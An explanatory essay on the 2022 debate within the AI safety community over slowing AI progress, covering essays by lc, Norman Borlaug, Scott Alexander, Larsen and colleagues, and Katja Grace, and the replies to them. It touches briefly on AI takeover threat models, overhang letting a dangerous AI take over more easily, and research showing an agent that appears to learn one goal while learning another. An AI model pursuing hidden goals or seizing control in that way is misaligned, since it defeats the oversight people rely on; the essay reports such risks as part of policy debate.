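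## What did the essays of April to August 2022 argue?

Before 2022, members of the AI safety community mostly argued about slowing AI in comment threads and in private. That year, three essays brought the question to a wider audience. In April, lc urged the community to persuade AI researchers to stop. In July, a writer using the name Norman Borlaug proposed burdening the industry with heavy regulation. In August, Scott Alexander explained why most people who feared AI were doing neither.

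### Why the question came up that spring

The posts that LessWrong users rated highest in April 2022 give a good idea of the mood. On 1 April someone explained new scaling laws, which predict how much a language model improves with more parameters and training text. Three days later someone wrote about Google's latest language model, which had 540 billion parameters, about three times as many as GPT-3. On 7 April a user tried out DALL·E 2, OpenAI's new image generator. The next day somebody called on the leaders of effective altruism to sound a "fire alarm" because AGI might be close, but later retracted the post. Not everyone shared the alarm, and in another post someone offered a bet to people who expected AGI soon.

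A commenter on lc's essay, who had argued against slowing AI for years, explained how shorter forecasts could change someone's mind. The commenter had reasoned that governments struggle to limit fossil fuels even though climate scientists almost all agree about the harm, whereas the only recognised experts on AI worked in the industry, as if everything people knew about climate change came from petroleum engineers and oil executives. It had therefore seemed best to convince the industry first and not antagonise it by calling for bans. But the commenter's median forecast for AGI had since moved from about 2040 to about 2030, which left much less time to convince the industry. The commenter had also stopped assuming that a ban would get easier as AGI approached and people saw how dangerous it was.

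On 2 April, Eliezer Yudkowsky announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". The title was an April Fool's joke, but the argument was serious. He thought humanity was not going to solve alignment, and that people should work on making its defeat less shameful. He measured dignity by the log odds of survival. The odds are *p* / (1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance that humanity survives, and each doubling of the odds adds one bit of dignity. Raising the chance from 0.1% to 0.2% adds about one bit, and raising it from 0.1% to 50% would add about ten.

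A delay is worth something on this scale only if it improves the odds. Yudkowsky gave some credit for restraint. He wrote that humanity would die with more dignity if DeepMind and Anthropic understood the danger and backed off, but that Facebook's AI laboratory would still destroy the world perhaps a year later.

On 5 June Yudkowsky (2022) followed this with *AGI Ruin*, a list of 43 reasons to expect disaster. He argued that people have to align the first dangerously powerful system on the first try, because a failure would kill everyone, and that they have to do so within a time limit. The limit exists because computer chips are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing their algorithms. He expected that two years after the leading developer became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well. If every powerful developer held back, that would only postpone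 the deadline, unless progress in both hardware and software stopped completely worldwide.

He also thought it would not help much for a careful company to build only weak, safe systems, since a careless one would build a strong system six months later. The careful company would need an AI powerful enough to stop all the others. His example was an AI that could destroy every graphics processor in the world. He did not recommend this, but used it to show roughly how much power the task required.

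The followers would probably take longer to catch up than the two years Yudkowsky estimated if the leading labs stopped publishing as well as building, since by his own account published research helps them. His argument also didn't rule out a worldwide halt, which he considered unrealistic in 2022. In April 2023 he called for one anyway, in *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough*.

His pessimism also made slowing AI look better by comparison. Someone who thinks alignment research will almost certainly fail has much less reason to protect it from a quarrel with the labs than someone who thinks it will probably succeed. Several people looked for other things to do. Jeffrey Ladish, who found talk of dying with dignity demotivating, replied on 6 April with *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*. In card games, "outs" are the cards that could still win a losing hand. lc had proposed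 one such out for AI the day before.

### lc's comparison with Iran

lc's essay, *What an actually pessimistic containment strategy looks like*, begins with Israel's efforts to stop Iran from getting nuclear weapons. Israel has built missile defences, but does not trust them to stop every warhead. It therefore also tries to delay the Iranian programme by getting allies to impose sanctions, sabotaging facilities and persuading nuclear scientists to defect.

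lc thought an Israeli strategist would not be swayed by the objection that Iran will get the bomb eventually, for three reasons. Iran might never succeed. It might succeed only after everyone now living in Israel had died. And even if it were going to succeed tomorrow, each day without an Iranian bomb would give every Israeli one more day to live.

In this comparison, alignment research is the missile defence. Many people on LessWrong thought AGI would be far worse than a nuclear-armed Iran, and some had little hope for the defence. lc expected such people to be interested in getting the leading AI researchers to stop, and was surprised to learn informally that such thinking was "taboo". lc soon withdrew that word in the comments, and the essay now has "quasi-taboo". People who had devoted their lives to preventing an AI catastrophe spent little time on outreach to DeepMind's researchers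 or on nonviolent resistance. lc thought the more pessimistic people were about alignment, the more of their time they should spend on slowing AI down.

lc valued delay for its own sake, which Yudkowsky mostly did not. An extra hour for 8 billion people adds up to about 900,000 years of life, or some 12,500 lifetimes of 73 years. That is a great deal by ordinary standards. It carries less weight with people whose main concern is the trillions who might live in the future, because for them a delay matters mainly if it changes whether humanity survives. One commenter doubted that a few hours would be worth a costly campaign. The calculation also reverses for anyone who expects AGI to go well, since each hour of delay is then an hour in which people die of diseases that AI might have cured.

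### One conversation with EleutherAI

lc had tried the idea on EleutherAI, a volunteer research group that built large language models and released them to the public. lc thought its work before 2022 had probably done more damage than OpenAI's. Its members coordinated on Discord, a chat service, and lc was surprised to find that many of them agreed that AGI was dangerous and liked to share rationalist jokes.

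lc told EleutherAI's alignment channel that its members seemed to be speeding up the deaths of everyone on the planet. They answered with a standard post defending their work, which lc had already read and found unconvincing. EleutherAI's *Why Release a Large Language Model* compares language models to Photoshop, which people learned to live with instead of banning. It also argues that large companies can keep a model behind a commercial service at almost no cost and call this safety, while troll farms carry on as before.

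lc then argued politely with Leo Gao and a couple of other members for about an hour. According to lc, some of them conceded that it had been a mistake to publish a blog post on rotary embeddings, a technique for telling a language model where each word stands in a text. Some also admitted to a perhaps unhealthy interest in publishing cool results, however dangerous. Soon afterwards the group began trying to use its models for alignment research. lc did not know whether the conversation had helped in the long run but suspected that it had.

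This is weak evidence, because it is one person's account of one conversation, and lc acknowledged that EleutherAI had already mentioned these plans in its standard post. *EleutherAI* (2022), the group's own history, dates the group's focus on alignment to its founding. The members may have done only what they already intended. Still, the conversation shows that a blunt challenge did not always lead to a quarrel.

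lc wanted someone to set up an institution to do this properly. It could talk to researchers more than once, test which approaches worked, and help people who wanted to leave find other careers. It would speak only to people already working towards AGI, so it would not risk giving anyone else the idea. lc did not feel up to founding it but offered to give it time.

### How readers responded

lc's essay became the highest-scoring LessWrong post of April 2022, with 678 points and 138 comments. Yudkowsky's post on dignity had 344 points but 545 comments. Points are only a rough sign of interest, because established users' votes count for more and people can vote years later. But several commenters also offered to help, and someone started a spreadsheet of people who wanted to work on the idea. lc did not know of any earlier LessWrong post on the subject. LessWrong's index lists one from 15 February,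 *How harmful are improvements in AI?*, which earned 15 points.

A common objection to urging researchers to quit AI labs was that only the most careful would leave. Suppose a lab employs 100 researchers, 20 of whom worry about AI, and a campaign persuades 10 of the worried ones to quit. If they are as productive as the rest, the lab loses at most about a tenth of its speed, while the share of worried staff falls from 20% to 11%. lc did not want alignment researchers to leave, but thought a capabilities researcher's good intentions mattered little if their work brought AGI closer. lc argued that nobody would tell an Iranian nuclear scientist to stay in the job as a check on more radical colleagues. lc added that many people who became worried would stay out of inertia, and could then push their employers towards safety.

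lc had the better of this exchange as far as ordinary researchers are concerned, because they could seldom stop a project anyway. The objection is stronger for the few people who could.

The top comment warned that a researcher accused by a stranger of hastening the apocalypse will probably tell the stranger to go away, and may later dismiss better arguments because they sound familiar. The commenter thought lc had got away with bluntness because EleutherAI's members already believed in the danger. lc agreed, and said this was why the approach had been so direct. Another commenter pointed out that most capabilities researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI did not share those beliefs. So lc had tested the method on an unusually receptive group, and would have needed a different method for the companies that mattered most.

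Other readers attacked the comparison with Iran:

- Iran has a limited number of nuclear engineers and centrifuges, but if DeepMind closed, other labs would hire its staff. lc replied that very few people could do the most important research, and that second-tier labs were far less effective.
- Israel is a state, while the safety community would be a "ragtag amateur effort" against something governments wanted. lc saw little sign that the American government was committed to AGI, and noted that private companies did most of the work.
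- Pressure can backfire. One reader cited the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, whose computer models predicted that sanctions would destroy the opposition to nuclear weapons inside Iran.
- AGI could also do enormous good, so careful people might do better to build a friendly one first. lc answered that nobody yet knew how to do that, even in theory.

One commenter brought up the killings of scientists that many people attribute to Israel, which lc had left out, and begged readers never to harm AI researchers. lc had proposed only talking to people and nonviolent resistance, but comparing a peaceful campaign to a covert war was a poor way to introduce it, particularly to researchers who might already suspect the safety community of hostility.

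The disagreement about Iran's engineers depended on what limited progress in AI. lc thought the limit was mostly the supply of new ideas from a few labs, and accepted that delay would no longer work once people knew how to build AGI for between $1 billion and $10 billion. lc also thought that there was little market demand for the labs' research and that executives funded it out of enthusiasm, so a wave of resignations might change their minds. Another reader was sceptical, noting that DeepMind had cut the cost of cooling Google's data centres by 40%. ChatGPT soon showed that there was demand. After that, persuading individual researchers to quit was a much less promising way to stop a company, because it had customers and could afford to replace the researchers who left.

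### Slowing AI with bad regulations

The July essay, *Slowing down AI progress is an underexplored alignment strategy*, was angrier than lc's. Its author wrote that thoughts of AGI were invading every part of life, and that kind, intelligent people were building something that might end the world. Forecasters on Metaculus gave humanity about 13 more years. The author knew "ZERO people" working to slow capabilities, and asked what the community had gained by trying not to alienate the labs.

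lc wanted to change researchers' minds, but Borlaug's plan did not need their agreement. It relied on the ability of modern societies to strangle things with rules, as a few thousand people at council meetings had done to American housing. Borlaug proposed a committee on "AI bias and public welfare" that would have to approve every new model before release, and an ethics review for academic papers. A publicity campaign would feature people who had lost their jobs to AI, and think tanks would send congressional staff reports on whichever harms their employers already cared about. The campaign would also exploit every accident, and would recruit effective altruists with connections in the Chinese Communist Party to do the same in China.

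The plan was partly dishonest, because its campaigners would talk about bias and jobs when their real concern was extinction. One commenter thought it would drag AI into the culture war and "summon a beast" the community could not control. Officials who believed the problem was bias would write rules about bias, companies would learn to look safe, and the rules might make it very hard to start new alignment organisations. This is a strong objection, because a committee that approved models for being unbiased would do nothing to stop a dangerous one and might reassure the public about it.

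Another comment tested the claim that getting AGI sooner is safer because it protects people from other catastrophes. Suppose AGI has a 60% chance of causing an existential catastrophe if it arrives in 2030 and a 50% chance if it arrives in 2050, and that it otherwise ends all such risks. Building it early gives humanity a 40% chance. If *r* is the risk of some other existential catastrophe in the 20 years between, waiting gives a chance of 0.5 × (1 − *r*), so the two are equal when

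0.5 × (1 − *r*) = 0.4,

which makes *r* 20%. With the commenter's guess at MIRI's own estimates, 99% in 2030 and 90% in 2050, *r* would have to be 90%. The 2008 conference figures that Nick Beckstead used imply a risk from other causes of only about 3% over 20 years. Waiting is therefore much safer on these numbers, provided that the extra time really does reduce the risk from AI by that much.

When someone shared the essay on the EA Forum, they added a Twitter thread by Kerry Vaughan, whom Borlaug had described as a "grumpy former EA founder". Vaughan argued that AGI labs were causing the problem the safety community was trying to solve. Even if Demis Hassabis and Sam Altman could be trusted not to release a dangerous system, he said, every paper they published and every researcher they trained made it easier for others to build one. He reported that a number of people in AI safety basically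 agreed with him but thought he shouldn't say so.

Forum users replied with versions of the unilateral disarmament argument. One added that if China caught up, American politicians might decide to speed AI up again. Another noticed that the argument also applies inside a company. If safety staff slow their employer down, it falls behind and they lose their influence over AGI, but if they never slow it down, it is unclear what their influence is for. A company with a comfortable lead can avoid this problem by giving up some of that lead to work on safety. If a company has no such lead, the argument against regulation is also a reason not to expect much from its safety staff.

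About a year later, the author admitted to writing *Slowing down AI progress is an underexplored alignment strategy* emotionally and without much care. In the author's view, people had rejected slowing AI in 2022 for some good reasons and many that now looked "pretty dumb". The author thought a better policy would require new systems to pass safety tests and to be reasonably interpretable, meaning that people could understand how they work inside. Eventually governments would cap the computing power used to train any model, and lower the cap as algorithms improved. If better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given ability each year, the cap would have to halve each year too.

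These proposals are much better than the original ones, because they target the systems the author feared and because campaigners could defend them honestly. But a cap on training would not remove the worry about overhang, because unused chips could pile up if manufacturers kept making them.

### Alexander's answer

Scott Alexander's *Why Not Slow AI Progress?*, published on 8 August, argued that AI safety worked as if oil companies and environmentalists belonged to one happy community. In the opening section, "The Broader Fossil Fuel Community", he imagined Exxon and Shell doing "fossil fuel capabilities" while Greenpeace did "fossil fuel safety". They would all go to the same parties, and Greta Thunberg might get bored of protesting and become a coal baron.

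He also gave a comparison for the other side. People who build aeroplanes and people who stop them from crashing have complementary goals, and nobody finds it odd that they work for the same company. Which comparison fits AI better depends on whether people can learn from failures. Aircraft engineers made flying safe partly by studying crashes. If Yudkowsky was right that the first serious failure of a powerful AI would kill everyone, nobody would be left to learn from it, and the aeroplane comparison would greatly understate the danger.

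Alexander wrote that his readers' most common question about AI safety was why the movement did not do more to oppose AI companies. The movement often asked itself the same thing, he added, citing essays by lc and Borlaug. Many outsiders had evidently noticed the gap between what safety advocates feared and what they did, which makes it harder to believe that the idea of a slowdown was too obscure for anyone to raise.

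He answered that the community and the labs had a sort of alliance, and that breaking it would be a mistake. The labs paid for good safety research and might cooperate on rules. The safety field also needed recruits, and most of the AI researchers it had not yet recruited were students, academics or contributors to open-source projects who felt neutral or positive about safety. If the community declared war on AI companies, these researchers might come to see it as Texas oilmen see environmentalists, as a hostile faction trying to destroy their way of life. He also worried about careless rivals and China, and concluded that the argument for betraying the labs was "pretty slim, actually".

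This is a good case against a hostile campaign but a weak one against slowing AI, because Alexander suggested several ways to slow it without such a campaign. They included regulation that the big companies might welcome, limits on the use of people's data, and safety standards from bodies such as America's National Institute of Standards and Technology. He later mentioned an interview in which Katja Grace discussed AI forecasting with Michael Trazzi. One part was titled "Contra Scott Alexander On Slowing Down AI Progress", but Alexander was not sure that she disagreed with him.

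The alliance was also supposed to be part of a plan. Alexander described AI policy as a growing field with brilliant people, and named the Centre for the Governance of AI, by then based in Oxford but independent of the university. But when he asked these people what the plan was, they told him that somebody else was probably working on it, or said, "Maybe the plan is a secret." He accepted that they had reasons to be discreet, but did not get the impression that they had made many breakthroughs.

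A commenter under lc's essay explained that policy researchers hoped to become the experts governments would turn to in a crisis, when officials might accept drastic measures, as they had with COVID lockdowns, and that noisy activism beforehand might damage governments' trust in them. On the EA Forum, another user had heard from policy specialists that they had more promising ideas than Borlaug's but were busy, and that the ideas were still rough. Waiting for a crisis is risky if the first real one might be fatal, and it can work only if somebody has prepared the drastic measures in advance.

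A couple of days after Alexander's essay, someone posted a question on the EA Forum titled *Slowing down AI progress?*. They wanted to know what effective altruists had concluded about slowing AI, and had found only one recent blog post on it. Nobody who answered could point to a consensus. One person doubted that the community could slow AI much but thought a few people should look into it, and suggested they start by studying technologies that countries had already restrained, such as biological weapons and human embryo editing.

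## What did the essays of November and December 2022 argue, and how were they answered?

Two more essays on slowing AI came out in late 2022, and their writers, unlike lc and Norman Borlaug, used their own names. In November, Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez argued that about half of all alignment researchers should work on delaying AGI. In December, Katja Grace went through the reasons people had given her for not slowing AI down and argued that none of them justified dismissing the idea.

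### The case for buying time

Akash Wasil posted *Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time* on November 5 (Akash, 2022). A few months earlier, Wasil and his two co-authors had encouraged nearly every technical person they met to work on the core problems of alignment, but they had since changed their minds. They thought AGI was likely within 5 to 15 years and that existing approaches to alignment probably wouldn't work.

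Larsen and colleagues mainly argued that delay multiplies everyone else's efforts, because putting AGI off by a year gives the whole field another year of research. They also thought some years were worth more than others. Suppose a company tests a nearly finished system, finds that it behaves dangerously, and holds it back for a year. Researchers would then know what kind of system they had to align, and might have powerful AI assistants to help them. Larsen and colleagues thought a year of research with such assistants could plausibly be worth 5 to 10 times a year of research in 2022. People who favored waiting to slow down had made a similar point, but Larsen and colleagues wanted researchers to start preparing for that moment right away.

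They also thought the best alignment researchers might be more than 50 to 100 times as valuable as typical ones, so a typical researcher could do more good by gaining time for the best ones than by doing research. They estimated that 80% of alignment researchers were working directly on alignment and wanted to reduce that to 50%. Among people who recruited for the field, they wanted the share working on buying time to rise from 10% to 30%.

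What they wanted these people to do was fairly mild. It included:

- conferences and talks that brought safety researchers together with staff from the AI labs
- papers that demonstrated theoretical worries in real systems, such as one showing that an AI agent can appear to learn one goal while actually learning another
- tests for dangerous behaviour, which Beth Barnes's team was developing in the hope that a company would delay a model that failed them
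- agreements to publish less about capabilities.

Their example of the last was a published technique that had made Google's language model PaLM about 15% faster. They reasoned that PaLM would have been slower if nobody had published it.

None of this required a public campaign, or persuading researchers to quit as lc had wanted. The labs were meant to cooperate in the slowdown. A reader, David Johnston, asked why the three called this "buying time" instead of "persuading AI researchers", since persuasion was the direct aim and time only one possible result. They had considered other labels, but thought most of the benefit would come from the extra time.

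Thomas Larsen considered the unilateral disarmament argument the strongest of the eight objections they answered. Their best guess was that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic were more than six months ahead of less careful companies, and they thought most of the danger came from having no solution to alignment at all. They were therefore willing to accept a higher risk that the wrong company would win in exchange for a better chance of finding a solution.

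### 300 researchers against 30,000

The next day an EA Forum user called Linch posted a rough calculation under Akash's essay. Linch had heard that about 300 people worked on alignment, and guessed that 30,000 worked on advancing AI capabilities. By these numbers, one more alignment researcher adds 1/300 to the field's output, while cancelling out one capabilities researcher's work slows progress by 1/30,000, a hundredth as much. On this simple view, people should switch to buying time only if they are about 100 times better at it than at alignment research. Linch suspected that the argument was missing something, and also had a strong intuition that the essay was right.

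Max Clarke thought that perhaps 30 people were really advancing alignment and 3,000 really advancing capabilities. The ratio is still 100 to 1, but 270 people would then have less to lose by switching. Each of them would have to influence about 11 capabilities researchers to reach all 3,000.

A user called Emrik objected that the number of capabilities researchers did not belong in the comparison. The total that matters is again yearly alignment research multiplied by the years left, so increasing either by 1% does the same good. In a field of 300, an average researcher contributes 1/300 of each year's work. A year spent buying time is therefore better than a year of research if it delays AGI by more than 1/300 of a year, or about 29 hours.

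Emrik's figure is the delay a person has to achieve, and Linch's ratio shows how hard this is if the delay comes from offsetting capabilities researchers one at a time. Together, they imply that a year spent buying time has to remove about 100 years of capabilities work. Persuading a single researcher to take a year off would remove only one. Changing a policy might remove enough, because a publishing rule that slowed the whole field by 1% for a year would be worth three years of one person's alignment research.

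If talent is as uneven as Larsen and colleagues believed, the requirement is lower. Suppose 10 of the 300 researchers each do as much as 50 of the others. The field then produces as much as 790 typical researchers would, and a typical researcher breaks even by gaining about 11 hours. The possibility of doing harm makes the requirement harder to meet. Someone with a 60% chance of gaining three days and a 40% chance of losing three gains only 14 hours on average.

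Linch replied that the number of capabilities researchers still mattered, because they had an interest in resisting a slowdown. By contrast, Linch wrote, companies would gladly use a cheap alignment method: "Maybe they'll even thank you." Emrik answered that more researchers also meant more people a good argument could reach. Emrik had at first called the essay's point about multiplying effort probably the most important thing they had read on the forum. They later became much less optimistic about buying time, but still thought it a high priority to investigate.

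The argument resembles the one in the 2016 thread, where a commenter concluded that safety research was hundreds of times more effective than trying to slow AI. By 2022 the alignment field was large enough that delaying AI by a day was worth a year of one person's work, so the case for delay was stronger than in 2016, even though capabilities research had also grown.

### Could the outreach do harm?

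Larsen and colleagues admitted that many of their proposals had serious risks and would work only if people carried them out extremely well. Their critics thought this was a good reason not to recommend the proposals to half the field.

Clarke pointed out that failed alignment research usually leaves the world as it was, while clumsy outreach may fail to delay AI and also make machine learning researchers less willing to cooperate. Another user, RobertM, doubted that research was so harmless. He argued that a good deal of progress in capabilities had come from projects started for the sake of safety, and gave OpenAI as his main example.

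Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote the longest criticism. He thought buying time might be the best use of his own career, but that the world would become a lot worse if more people followed the essay's advice. He expected a community devoted to persuasion to start exaggerating and lying to gain influence. He also thought warnings could speed up AI development, because people who hear how powerful AGI will be often want a say in how it is used. When a commenter asked why the community couldn't give up a little integrity to win political power when the world was at stake, Habryka answered that people who give up some of their honesty tend to care less about keeping the rest.

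Another commenter, Jan Kulveit, said more bluntly that anyone this essay could persuade to switch was probably a poor choice for the job. It seemed to him that the three had reinvented AI governance under another name without learning what people in that field already knew. He feared an influx of people who understood neither the technical problem nor the strategic one.

The best evidence on this point appeared under the trio's follow-up post, *Ways to buy time*, which listed more proposals. A safety researcher at one of the labs had asked at least 19 people to make the case for working on alignment, and only two gave an argument that the researcher did not consider clearly flawed. People often couldn't explain why InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that seemed to do what its users wanted, would stop doing so if scaled up. The researcher guessed that about 50 people in the world could pass the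 test, and thought large-scale outreach would at best create a "mass delusion of incorrect beliefs" that happened to slow AI down.

This was an informal test with one judge, and some of the people who failed might have passed with a few months' practice. But moving half of a 300-person field would have required 150 people, three times as many as the researcher thought could argue the case well. The criticism is therefore a strong objection to the numbers Larsen and colleagues proposed, but a much weaker one to having a few skilled people do this work, which Habryka and the lab researcher both supported.

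### Grace's double standard

Grace published *Let's think about slowing down AI* on 22 December. AI Impacts (2022) described the essay as an answer to "18 or so reasons to reflexively dismiss slowing down AI". It covers arms races, China and the charge of betraying friends at the labs, but her main complaint was that people had made so little effort before giving up.

Grace illustrated this with an imaginary conversation. One group says that AI might kill everyone, so they should design a godlike AI of perfect goodness to prevent it. Others call this extremely ambitious, but the first group think they are smart enough to try. After a decade and a half they give up. When somebody suggests stopping the dangerous AI, the first group answer that they aren't "delusional" enough to think they could coordinate so many people.

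She wrote that slowing AI was certainly hard, but not obviously much harder than building safe machines capable of taking over the world before anyone built dangerous ones. Yet people met the difficulties of alignment with enthusiasm and took the difficulties of coordination as reasons to stop. She called this a "can't do attitude" and compared it to a friend who is invited to the beach and replies that it might be windy, that a parcel is due and that their jacket needs washing. If people had treated alignment this way, she argued, Eliezer Yudkowsky would have noticed the obstacles in 2005 and given up, and there would have been no AI safety community.

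One LessWrong commenter objected that companies with enormous resources, not the community, were building the godlike AI, while "a bunch of nerds off to the side" researched how to aim it. On this view, alignment was a more modest project than Grace suggested, because a small group could work out a method and offer it to whoever built the AI. A slowdown would need the consent of companies and governments that did not want one.

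One reason to be more careful with coordination than with research, which Clarke had given in November, is that a failed attempt can make later attempts harder. But that is a reason to think before acting, and Grace was mostly asking people to think. She could "go either way" on whether any particular attempt to slow AI in the near term was a good idea, though she tentatively guessed that it was. She was much more confident that people should not rule out such a large range of policies without examining them.

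### Technologies that people held back

Grace disputed the common assumption that nobody can stop a useful technology. She argued that people leave most possible technologies undeveloped, including valuable ones, and that worries about safety or ethics had greatly slowed fields such as medical research, nuclear energy, fracking, genetically modified food, geoengineering and human cloning.

One of her examples was a vaccine against strep A. She wrote that the bacterium kills 500,000 people a year and that the US Food and Drug Administration had banned human trials of vaccines against it from the 1970s to the 2000s. Her account of the ban is roughly right. The agency issued the rule in 1979, after several children in an earlier trial developed rheumatic fever, and formally revoked it in the mid-2000s, although researchers had begun testing a new vaccine in people a few years earlier. Fear of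 a rare side effect held up a potentially very valuable product for about two decades.

Her example of recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, is less encouraging. Biologists agreed in 1974 to suspend some experiments, and at Asilomar in February 1975 they replaced most of the moratorium with safety rules. The pause lasted well under a year, and by 1982 American regulators had approved insulin made by engineered bacteria. The biologists showed that scientists can stop voluntarily and make safety a condition of continuing. But they were a small group using a new technique, and no large industry yet depended on it.

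Grace thought that even without deliberate restraint, the economic forces behind technology were weaker than people believed. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930. If people could neglect an incentive that large for a decade, the profits from AI might not make it unstoppable. However, by December 2022 several well-funded companies were already working hard on AI, so it was past the stage at which people might neglect it.

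A commenter on LessWrong doubted that nuclear power was a success for caution, because countries had restricted its peaceful use while doing comparatively little to stop nuclear weapons. If AI followed the same pattern, the public would lose many of the benefits and armies would still build the most dangerous systems. This is a serious problem for anyone who would be satisfied with any slowdown, because public disapproval affects a company selling a product more than it affects a secret military project.

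### Ordinary ways to slow AI

Grace suspected that the words "slow down AI" made people think of terrorism, sabotage or an impossibly perfect global agreement. Most of the methods she listed were much more ordinary. Researchers could produce demonstrations of dangerous behaviour, write opinion pieces or science fiction, and go on television. Laboratories could agree in advance how to respond to particular situations, for example by bringing in outside reviewers or pausing a line of research.

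She also suggested changing how scientists publish. A journal could check a result and announce that somebody had found it, but withhold the details and keep a record so that the discoverer received credit later. Physicists had done something similar around 1940 to keep nuclear research from Germany. Some sent papers to journals to establish their claim and asked the editors to delay publication indefinitely. Her proposal might have appealed to Yudkowsky, who had complained that researchers had to publish to advance their careers.

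Grace argued that coordination did not require a treaty either. The whole world cooperates in not eating sand because hardly anyone wants to eat it. People avoid wearing Victorian dress in the street because it would look odd, though many find it more beautiful than modern clothes. Other norms survive because people punish those who break them, and even those who fail to condemn the offenders. Restraint on AI could spread in any of these ways. If building AI is likely to kill the builder, accurate information might be enough to stop people. If building it merely becomes disreputable, fewer people will want to do it, and countries may pass similar laws without negotiating them.

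The best objection to the comparison with sand is that nobody chooses between building a deadly AI and building none. A commenter proposed asking instead whether to build an AI 1% better than the best existing one. Usually the answer is yes, because the new system makes better pictures or predicts more proteins and kills nobody. One of these steps may kill everyone, but nobody knows which. If 99 labs think the next step is too dangerous and one disagrees, that lab can still take it.

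So shared information is enough only if people agree both that the danger exists and where it lies. Grace herself had pointed out that people with mistaken beliefs or unusual values would still be a problem. Her other methods partly address this problem, since a law or a strong stigma can restrain even a lab that disagrees.

Commenters also disputed whom campaigners would need to persuade. Grace found strangers receptive to the idea that AI could be dangerous, and guessed that convincing the ten most important leaders of AI labs would produce a decent slowdown, though she admitted having little evidence. One reader, Jeroen_W, reported a "wildly different experience" in which friends and family thought he was crazy. Another thought the public mattered less than scientists and officials. That commenter said President Obama had asked his scientific advisers about Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*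 and concluded that the problem was not immediate enough to need attention.

### A year's delay and clumsy rules

Yudkowsky had asked what a delay was for if everyone died at the end. Grace answered that a one-year delay gives the world's 8 billion people another 8 billion years of life between them, and only a tiny part of that has to go into useful work on AI. She also argued that international relations might improve enough to allow an agreement that had been out of reach, and that the public can change its mind quickly, as it did about COVID in February 2020.

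Changes in opinion matter especially because one delay may lead to another. If each year gained has a 50% chance of leading to one more, the average total delay is two years, including the first. With an 80% chance, it is five. Grace also doubted that a year or two was the most anyone could hope for, since regulation and public dislike had often delayed other technologies for much longer.

She was equally unworried about regulators who did not understand AI. She argued that speeding up a particular technology requires knowing how it works, but slowing down a broad area does not, because there are many more ways to make something work badly than to make it work well. When officials write poor rules, she said, many things usually take longer. Borlaug's July plan had relied on the same idea.

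Grace's readers raised two objections to this. One guessed that a ban on training runs costing more than $10 million would bring AGI slightly closer, because researchers would turn from building larger models to inventing better algorithms. Another saw a tension between her trust in indiscriminate rules and her wish to keep good technologies. She had suggested that people who hoped AI would extend their lives could still get much of what they wanted from narrow medical systems, but a badly aimed law might delay those systems as much as the dangerous ones.

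Grace was probably right that clumsy rules slow things down, but it also matters which things they slow. A law that halved progress on medical AI and cut progress towards AGI by only a tenth would count as a slowdown, but few people in the community would have wanted it.

She also argued that people who haven't thought hard about a question should choose actions that are good under most assumptions. She thought slowing a dangerous technology was such an action, while joining an arms race was good only under a very specific theory. A commenter replied that many people around the US government would say the opposite, that staying ahead of China was the obviously sensible policy and the idea that AI might kill everyone was the specific theory. The principle therefore doesn't settle the argument between people whose assumptions differ this much.

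### Shah, Brundage and Karnofsky

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind whom Grace thanked in her essay, gave two main reasons for scepticism. Another user copied them to the EA Forum discussion of the essay. The first was overhang, meaning that better algorithms, as well as better chips, would make it easier for a dangerous AI to take over later. He compared this to a joke that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months.

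His other reason was that a slowdown would probably penalise careful companies most. If the public demanded limits on computing power for companies building AGI, the rules might bind the companies that had safety teams and spoke openly about AGI. A company that dismissed the idea of AGI could say it was just making powerful tools and carry on. Shah added that he personally had limited time and preferred to spend it on alignment.

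Lawmakers could avoid much of the second problem by basing limits on how much computing power a company uses, whatever it calls its product. Overhang is harder to avoid, because limits on chip production would not stop researchers from improving algorithms on modest computers. Shah's objection is therefore strongest against a temporary halt to only the largest training runs. But safety research would also continue during such a halt, so the objection doesn't show that the halt would do more harm than good.

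Miles Brundage of OpenAI made a different complaint in a comment on *Katja Grace* (peterhartree, 2022), an EA Forum post that shared the essay. He thought Grace had grouped together very different activities, many of which were already happening. He defined slowing AI more narrowly, as slowing the growth of capabilities, so agreeing on best practices or releasing products more cautiously did not count. Another user asked whether cautious releases would slow capabilities anyway by reducing the companies' income.

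Brundage thought the connection was weak. He argued that chips had become cheaper largely because of video games and other products, and that investors funded labs such as DeepMind partly as a long-term bet. Restraint was also "not all or nothing". A company could release the same system more or less safely, and the main obstacle to doing better was a shortage of good ideas and of people to carry them out. He thought labs had plenty of room for restraint without seriously harming their interests.

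This position usefully corrected the view that the only choices were full speed and a halt. It was also convenient for a lab employee, because it asked the labs to give up very little. Brundage warned repeatedly that the situation might change as companies released more powerful language models. If a company's income comes to depend on releasing its best model before its competitors do, caution becomes much more expensive.

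The post that shared Grace's essay recommended reading it alongside *Racing Through a Minefield*, which Holden Karnofsky had just published on his blog, Cold Takes. His essay offered the main alternative picture of the problem that month. He imagined AI developers racing across a minefield. A developer that hurries may set off a mine and harm everyone, but one that moves too slowly may let a reckless competitor get ahead and set one off.

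Karnofsky answered with a mix of measures. He argued that careful developers should use alignment research to find a safe way to build AI, warn others about the dangers, avoid racing each other and keep dangerous information from reckless people. He also wanted somebody to watch for projects about to cause a disaster and stop them. Once developers had safe AI, they could use it to defend against dangerous systems. The plan included slower progress, mostly by agreement among careful developers, but it still needed some of them to stay near the front of AI development.

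Grace and Karnofsky agreed on much, including the value of warnings and secrecy. They differed mainly over who should act. Karnofsky wrote largely for careful developers and people who could help them, and for them stopping alone may well be a mistake. Grace asked what anyone in the world could do, including legislators, chip makers and the public. Karnofsky's plan depends on careful developers having enough of a lead to look for dangers, and slowing the whole field could give them more time.

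### How much did Grace's essay change?

Grace's essay received 551 points and 182 comments on LessWrong, fewer points but more comments than lc's. Lizka highlighted it on the EA Forum on 26 December and particularly recommended its list of ways to slow AI. Jeroen_W wrote that Grace had moved him away from Scott Alexander's arguments, which he had found persuasive. By September 2023, an introductory AI safety course was assigning the essay.

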